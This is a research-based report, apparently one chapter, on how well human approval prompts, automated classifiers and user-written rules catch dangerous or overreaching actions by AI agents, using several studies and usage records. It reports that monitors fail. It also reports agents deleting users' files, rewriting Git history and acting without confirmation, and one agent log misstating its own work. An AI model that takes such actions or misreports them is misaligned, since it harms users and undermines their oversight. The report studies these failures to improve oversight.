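To measure how well people review such prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

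According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

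| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. Human review would have stopped few of those, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so people tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed.

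In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 90% of catastrophic actions cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 52% to 7%. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, would cut it to 47%.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue. Seeing fifty harmless prompts is a good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, but it isn't a good reason to approve a dangerous command after reading it, so the testers were probably reading less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

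Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the prompt appeared after roughly the same amount of time in every session, the testers who had already answered 50 other prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it wherever it appeared.

The testers also had little reason to care what happened, because they were working in a test environment with files that weren't theirs. Someone with her own thesis on the disk might read more carefully. But the command in the test should have been easier to catch than a real one. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be careful, and a command inserted from outside probably had little to do with the task, whereas the command that deleted the Davidovs' photographs looked like part of tidying a desktop.

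It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text, but the caption of a chart that Willison describes calls them "paid developers". This matters because a tester who couldn't read the command had no way to judge it.

Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the classifier did better than people. Its announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless requests in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to be due to chance, but its size could depend heavily on which commands Anthropic chose.

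In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers. But the evidence for this decision comes from coding, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why user-written rules protected least

Yan's 113 participants supervised the scripted day described earlier, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach. The first group had to allow or deny every action. For the second group, an AI model screened the actions, allowed some and left the rest to the user. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

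| | Approval of every action | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap with automated screening was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

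The screening model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. If it had blocked the ten uncertain cases instead of sending them to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user wanted, including the ride to the airport. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions itself, so "automated screening" means something different in the two studies.

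The rules protected people least because most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were asked to approve 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The rules group did worse than the first group because its members approved prompts more often. Being asked doesn't fully explain the difference, since the first group also had to decide about every overreach action. If the rules group had approved its 199 prompts at the first group's rate of 40%, it would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the first group.

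Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they saw only about 11 prompts each. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the rules group's overreach went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group, so the difference isn't just due to more cautious people dropping out of the figures by choosing "never". Writing rules may have made people feel protected, so they took each prompt as a sign that the system was working rather than as a warning. The study didn't test this, but participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

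Some participants also approved actions similar to ones they had ruled out in questions before the simulated day. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched an action that the participant had said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Stated and revealed acceptance clearly differed, but this doesn't show which is the better guide to what people want. An agent buying an unspecified extra may sound worse than a specific purchase, such as 12 dollars of travel insurance.

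The assignment of participants to groups is a weakness. The software assigned people at random at first, but this left too few in the rules group, so Yan later recruited 19 of its 35 members for that group alone. Without them, the gap with the first group was 25 points, so the extra recruits didn't create the result.

Only 16 of the 94 usable participants in the first round were in the rules group. If participants had been equally likely to be assigned to each group, a rules group that small would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The odds of assignment may have been unequal, or more people may have quit when they had to write rules. If more people did quit, those who stayed could differ from the other groups in how readily they approve things.

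The actions were also mild. The table gives approval rates for five of the seven.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
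| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nearly everyone approved the phone call, and that was not clearly a mistake. Some people may have thought a lounge pass was a nice idea, and even if the day had been real, the user would have lost little. The results therefore show how people respond when an agent oversteps in small ways. A user who allows a 25-dollar purchase might still refuse to let an agent delete everything in a folder.

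### Regret over an email that went well

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people reacted after an agent had acted. They classified five tasks by stakes and reversibility, then had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete them with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

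| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

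Pochampally and colleagues consider it safe to claim that high stakes alone don't explain how much the students wanted to approve an action. The submission check came last, although it should have come first if the students had mainly wanted to approve high-stakes actions. The email and the internship recommendation had the same stakes, yet the wish to approve was more than two points higher for the email.

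It is harder to show that irreversibility explains the loss of trust. The researchers also labelled the submission check irreversible, but it did not cause the same loss, probably because the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. The email task was the only one in which the agent itself did something that could not be undone, but it was also the only one that reached another person, a professor. The students also rated it the least successful task, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result.

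An experiment would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them. For example, the agent could send an email that the user can or can't unsend within an hour, to a professor or to her own second address, about a trivial question or a job offer. Comparing the eight resulting versions of the task would show how much each property matters.

Twenty students were enough to detect the large difference between the email and the submission check, especially since each student rated both (p < 0.001 for the wish to approve). The bigger limitation is that there were only five tasks. More students would make the averages more precise, but the email would still differ from the submission check in several ways at once. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. The email came second, so it may have been their first surprise, and they may have been less easily startled afterwards.

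Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One wrote that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided" but that sending without a check might be risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning unhappiness that the agent did something the user would not have authorised, even though it did it well.

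The task was to have the agent send the email, so sending it wasn't overreach in the usual sense. One student admitted asking for this but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The student had authorised the email in general but wanted to see the text before it went out.

The schedule task is a clearer case of an unrequested action. OpenClaw saved a file in the students' folder without telling them, and eight of the 20 said this surprised them, even though the schedule was useful and the file did no harm.

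The evidence for regret is also limited. The researchers inferred it from written comments rather than asking students to rate it. The comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. No comparison group had an agent that showed a draft first, so we can't tell how much regret a preview would have prevented.

If the finding holds up, a very low rate of catastrophic failure would not answer this objection, because the students objected to an action that had caused no loss. But being asked does not necessarily protect users. Yan's participants also wanted the agent to ask, and then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. The students' answers hint at the same problem. They strongly wanted to approve the email (4.65), but rated the need to supervise that task at only 2.60, not reliably higher than for the other tasks.

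### Checking an agent's record after it has finished

A user who steps away while an agent works has to rely on the agent's record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people find mistakes in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web for its user and keeps a list of its steps with screenshots.

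In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket, when the basket held only two.

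The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People who missed errors often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable. People used each design on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

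For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply these counts:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
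| Right answers rejected out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because they raised two fewer false alarms. They also caught errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

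The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the checklist's green ticks were the cause. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was wrong.

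A better display can still help people find out what an agent did, which is easier than judging whether it was right. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' records 38% faster than with an ordinary interface, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. They only had to find information, such as which files an agent had produced.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study checked answers to questions and could search the web to do so. They did not check deletions or payments. A web search would not show a user whether the folder her agent deleted had a copy.

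### What people refuse and what they notice

Yan's first group refused 60% of mild overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of clearly dangerous commands. One might expect people to refuse dangerous commands more often. At least three explanations are possible, and no one has tested them separately.

One reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, whereas the testers saw a command, which may give no hint of its effects. Another is that Yan's participants had only supervision to do, while for the testers each prompt interrupted their coding. How often problems came up may also matter, since over a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while each tester saw only one dangerous prompt.

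Yan's results give the last explanation little support. Overreach made up 70% of the screening group's prompts, compared with 39% when people approved everything, so under the prevalence effect the screening group should have refused more of it. That group refused slightly less, though the difference may be due to chance. Overreach was also so common in both groups that the effect may hardly apply.

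People seem more willing to object when others can see what the agent does. The public post had the lowest approval rate in all three of Yan's groups, and the students reacted most strongly to the email. This instinct is sensible, but it does little to protect users from an agent that quietly deletes something at home.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills check a coding agent's work. The code was correct, failed tests that participants could run, or passed those tests despite a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

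After a visible failure, users may check an agent's work more carefully, but perhaps only until its next success. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is only a hint, since the second figure comes from six people, and participants overall caught about 40% of hidden defects both before and after a visible failure.

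Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to AI also caught no more defects than those who rarely did. Programming skill seemed to matter more. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Most users of personal agents are closer to the beginners, and using an agent every day won't make them experts in file systems.

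### Why no experiment has tested a real catastrophe

Participants in these studies had nothing of their own at stake, and all of them ran into trouble within a single session. If each action produces one prompt and one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, someone who answers 50 prompts per session would be asked about a catastrophic action roughly once every 2,000 sessions. Danger was far more common in the Anthropic test that found a 5% refusal rate.

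An experiment with real losses would be possible in principle, but no ethics committee should approve one, because it would destroy some participants' files. If 1,000 people used such an agent for a month at 200 actions a day, about 58 of them would have at least one catastrophic failure.

A safer approach would be to plant dangerous requests in people's own agents over several months and block the commands from running, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive such requests, without knowing when. With one request per person, 1,000 participants would give about as many observations as Anthropic's test, but the files would be their own and dangerous requests would be much rarer. This would show whether people refuse the requests, but not what they do after a loss, because nobody would lose anything.

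To study that, researchers could follow a large group of ordinary users and wait for accidents that would have happened anyway. If the true rate were one catastrophic failure per million actions, about 70 of 1,000 users would have one within a year at the same pace of use. At one per 10 million, about seven would, which is too few to say much about how people react.

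## Records of how people use deployed agents

Companies that run agents hold records of millions of sessions in which people had their own work at stake. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures from such records, mostly about Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The figures cover how often people approve actions, interrupt the agent or turn off approval prompts, but this behaviour does not necessarily mean that people accept the risk.

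### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

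Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It takes their extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting support this only in part, because many had little to do with danger. Of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% involved the user supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally.

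The rise in automatic approval doesn't prove that individual users came to trust the agent more. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged about five a day, so the experienced users are an unusual group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically and 800 never do. If 80 of the first group and 120 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically is 20% among new users and 40% among experienced ones, even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people learning where the setting is.

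The same study looked at 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. Claude judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, that would be about 11 a week. If one action in 100,000 were catastrophic, and all catastrophic actions were in this small group, each irreversible action would have a 1 in 800 chance of being catastrophic. But a delete command often doesn't show whether another copy exists, so Claude could easily have classified the deletion of William Baude's notes either way.

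### Approval rates and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. The two figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic doesn't describe the users or prompts behind either one.

Someone who approves 97% of prompts could still have excellent judgement. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random also has an approval rate of 97%, but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones. Distinguishing careful reviewers from random ones requires a prompt that is known to be dangerous, which Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers included.

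Users treat plans very differently from prompts. Claude Code can describe how it intends to do a task before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans. People have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted. But the difference does suggest that people who click through prompts are still willing to object when they understand the choice and care about it.

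A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. The share of users who work this way may differ, because some people run more sessions than others. For example, if nine people each run one session a day with prompts and a tenth runs three without, 25% of sessions skip prompts but only 10% of users chose to skip them. At some point, 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system).

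Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had done so. Many of their rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic regards as essentially the same as allowing any command. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid being asked about one harmless script may not realise that it also approves scripts that could delete her home directory.

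### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compared harm under manual approval with harm in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allowed the company to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database.

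Harm at that level or above, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Neither figure is the chance of serious harm in ordinary use. That chance would be

$$P(H) = P(F)\,P(H \mid F) + P(N)\,P(H \mid N)$$

where $H$ is serious unrequested harm, $F$ a flagged session and $N$ one that nobody flagged. Anthropic published only $P(H \mid F)$. If its systems flag one manually approved session in 1,000 and miss no serious harm, 6.3% becomes 63 harmful sessions per million. If they flag one in 20, it becomes 3,150 per million.

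Even the ranking of the two modes could change. Suppose the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual approval sessions, perhaps because they counted a blocked action as a warning sign. Auto mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions per million, since three times 2.4% is 7.2%.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode could equally look worse than it is if people used it for long, ambitious tasks. Only an experiment that assigned the modes at random could settle this.

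Using a model as the grader adds error, but that error doesn't necessarily favour auto mode. If the grader caught every harmful session but also wrongly marked 2% of the others as harmful, the true figures would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a much wider relative gap than Anthropic reported.

### Reasons programmers give for approving

Usage records show what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their answers included:

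| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Habit, fatigue and deadlines came up in the interviews. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another found it exhausting to read every prompt. A third said that with three hours left to deliver something, he would read nothing and just test whether the result worked.

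Users also cared whether they could undo an action. One interviewee relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes, and preferred to delete things himself when deletion was justified. In the survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to approve a request to delete files than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never approve one. 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

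An approval in a company's records could therefore come from someone who has read the command, has a backup, or is in a hurry. The researchers conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Otherwise, an agent might infer from a week of rushed approvals that its user no longer wants to be asked about deletions.

Participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody observed how they answered prompts. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The limits participants would set on agents also fit coding better than personal assistance. Of those surveyed, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which a personal agent needs for much of its work.

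### Evidence from other agents

Independent researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the rest from agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But they pushed back in other ways in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its work had failed.

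Most of this supervision happens after the agent has finished a piece of work. That suits programming, where people can discard what they don't like. Developers kept only 59% of the agents' code in the version they saved to their project. Checking afterwards is much less useful when the agent has already sent an email.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting severe failures. It covers 20,574 coding sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identifies 16,118 breakdowns to which the developer objected. Of these, 90.5% led only to wasted effort or lost trust, and another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved there.

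At face value, 11 cases in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,870 sessions, or roughly one a year for someone with five sessions a day. However, the count depends on a language model's severity ratings, which matched those of human experts in only 64% of a sample of 100. If the model wrongly put one in 1,000 of the milder breakdowns into the worst category, that alone would produce 16 cases.

The true number could also be higher. Tang and colleagues counted only failures that developers complained about in the chat, which leaves out any that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment. They also used only logs that developers had made public, usually by saving them in the project itself, and a developer whose project was destroyed by an agent may have no log left to publish. But not all of the 11 "hard to reverse" cases were catastrophic. In one, an agent finalised a software release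 without confirmation.

A much larger collection, *AgentLogs* (2026), holds 635,886 sessions, nearly all from the cloud version of GitHub's Copilot. It includes sessions regardless of outcome, even those that ended in an error, and argues that SWE-chat's way of collecting logs favours successful sessions. The Copilot agent submits its work as a pull request, so developers mostly review a finished proposal instead of approving actions on their own computers. Even a complete record of its use would therefore provide little evidence of how people respond when an agent asks to empty a folder.

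There is less evidence from outside programming. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside groups studied summaries of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford University group found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people most often did this when seeking professional guidance, for instance on a legal or financial question, which is very different from letting an agent sign a contract. There seem to be no published approval or interruption rates for agents that handle ordinary people's email, shopping or bank accounts.

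### Starr's inference from behaviour to acceptance

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Starr set out a method for inferring from people's behaviour which risks they accept. He assumed that society reaches a reasonable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, and that this balance should be visible in accident statistics and economic data.

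Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities such as skiing and private flying, he estimated the benefit from what people spent on them. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones, and that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. By that rule, an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

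One could argue that people must find the risk acceptable, since they choose to use agents, keep paying for them and often switch off the approval prompts. This evidence has a clear advantage over surveys, because someone who turns down a useful agent has to do the work herself, while a survey respondent can demand near-perfect safety without giving anything up.

But Starr relied on technologies with long accident records, and he assumed that the preferences those records revealed were lasting. By 1969, cars had been killing people for decades, and governments counted the deaths and newspapers reported them. Many personal agents for the general public are only months old, and nobody publishes how often they cause catastrophic losses. Users have had little time to reach a balance between risk and benefit through trial and error.

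Individual users also don't know the real risk of a catastrophe, so their continued use shows what they believe about the risk, not that they would accept the real one. Suppose an agent saves its user work worth 20 dollars a week, a catastrophe would cost her 10,000 dollars, and she cares only about her average gain. She should keep the agent as long as she thinks the weekly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 500. If the agent takes 1,400 actions a week and fails catastrophically once in a million actions, her expected loss is 14 dollars a week and she is right to keep it. If it fails once in 100,000, her expected loss is about 140 dollars a week and she should stop. She will probably behave the same way in both cases, because most weeks pass without a catastrophe.

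Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, whose 1978 survey offered an alternative to Starr's method, also objected that the method assumes people have real freedom of choice in the market. Users of agents often have little such freedom. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser.

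A user who skips every prompt may therefore dislike the risk but dislike hundreds of interruptions more. Claude Code offered a third option, an isolated environment called a sandbox, but Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability needs configuring there. The same user might immediately accept a better option that took no more effort, such as automatic backups of everything the agent touched.

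### The October change of default

Defaults weaken the inference further. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on these plans would get the same default the next week. Many of the people affected are not programmers, since Anthropic had merged its Cowork agent with ordinary chat on individual plans in September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*.

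Suppose that 10% of an app's users had chosen automatic review before it became the default, and 90% were using it a week later. Most people probably just left the setting alone, but Starr's reasoning would imply that acceptance had risen ninefold in a week. Likewise, people who kept approving each action under the old default hadn't necessarily rejected automatic review.

The new default may well be safer than the old one, as Anthropic's tests suggest, but that doesn't mean users have consented to it. A user could benefit from automatic review without knowing that it had replaced her own approval, and could believe that Claude would still ask before every deletion.

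The risk a user accepts by keeping the default also depends on what the product blocks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, automatic approval is the default when Claude works in the user's browser through Cowork, but Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete files or emails in any mode. The guide advises people to stay close or consider manual approval when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved. A user who has read this advice and still chooses automatic approval gives better evidence of accepting the risk than one who never opened the menu.

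Auto mode also has to infer what the user has agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what Claude's users wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking Claude to "clean up" a pull request doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

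People who override a default give stronger evidence, because they have at least made a choice. Before auto mode existed, skipping all prompts was the easiest way to let Claude Code work uninterrupted. Auto mode now does nearly the same with a safety check, so anyone who still turns off every check is more plausibly accepting extra risk, provided they know what the check does. A company could learn more by having a random group of new users choose a mode, with none preselected, and comparing their choices with those of people who started on the default.

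## How to tell users about rare severe failures

Someone who switches off an agent's safety checks gives good evidence of accepting the risk only if she knows what she could lose and how likely that is. An honest notice would have to tell her:

- the harm, such as losing files that have no other copy;
- its chance over a stated period of use, such as a year at three requests a day;
- how uncertain that chance is, and what the estimate is based on;
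- whether anyone can undo the loss, and by when;
- who pays for it;
- what would lower the risk.

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk covers only the harm and its probability, but the incidents of 2026 show why a warning should also include what users can do after a failure. Nick Davidov, for example, learned that he had 30 days to recover his family's photographs only because he called Apple.

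### Numbers, words and pictures

Most of the evidence on how to present small risks comes from medicine, because patients often have to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster.

Risks are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. Grimes and Snively (1999), in *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks*, asked 633 women which of two risks was greater. When the risks were given as 8.9 and 2.6 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly. When the same risks were given as 1 in 112 and 1 in 384, only 56% did, perhaps because some thought the bigger number meant the bigger risk. Users might make the same mistake if a company gives its agents' failure rates as 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 20,000. The company could write 125 and 50 per million instead.

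The "1 in X" format also makes a single risk look larger. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) combined 11 comparisons involving 1,131 people and found that a chance such as "1 in 12" seemed higher than the equivalent "10 in 120". The difference was modest, at 0.42 standard deviations, and three of the paper's own five experiments found no significant effect.

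Percentages may work at least as well as frequencies. *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011) tested several formats on nearly 3,000 US adults and found that readers understood percentages slightly better than frequencies out of 1,000. It's unclear whether this would hold for a figure as small as 0.001%.

Words are much worse than numbers at telling users how likely a rare failure is. European drug leaflets call a side effect "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 heart patients either a word like this or the number and asked how likely each side effect was.

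| Side effect | Actual chance | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that pancreatitis was "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of about 450. Those who read the numerical risk still overestimated it by a factor of about 50, although a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. A company that calls data loss "rare" might alarm people more than one that gives the probability. But high estimates don't necessarily lead to precautions, and most players in the farm management game didn't insure against the rarest hazard.

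People also choose differently depending on whether a notice describes the good outcome or the bad one. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after it, while nobody died during radiation. When people read how many patients would live, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they read how many would die. An agent's maker could similarly write that 99.99% of runs cause no serious loss or that 0.01% cause one, and a fair notice would give both figures.

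An icon array is a grid of dots or figures, one per person, with those who suffer the harm in a different colour. Hawley, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2008) tested six formats on 2,412 people in *The Impact of the Format of Graphical Presentation on Health-Related Knowledge and Treatment Choices*. Tables were best at conveying exact numbers but worse at conveying the overall message, while icon arrays conveyed both adequately.

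Icon arrays can also reduce the influence of stories. In *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) told people that surgery cured 75% of patients with a heart condition and a milder treatment cured 50%. They added stories from patients who had or hadn't recovered. The mix of stories swayed people who had seen only the numbers, but had no clear effect on those who had also seen an icon array. Icon arrays could therefore help people who know agents mainly from news reports about deleted files to judge the risk. However, showing a chance of 1 in 10,000 takes a grid of 10,000 dots with one in colour, so icon arrays suit the larger risk over a year better than the risk per run.

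Companies that admit uncertainty may lose only a little of their users' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read figures such as an unemployment rate, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words ("could be somewhat higher or lower") rather than as a numerical range. These results favour ranges, but the ranges in official statistics are usually narrow. The range for an agent's rate of severe failures might run from zero to a figure that would put many people off, and users might react to that quite differently.

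### Warnings that people stop reading

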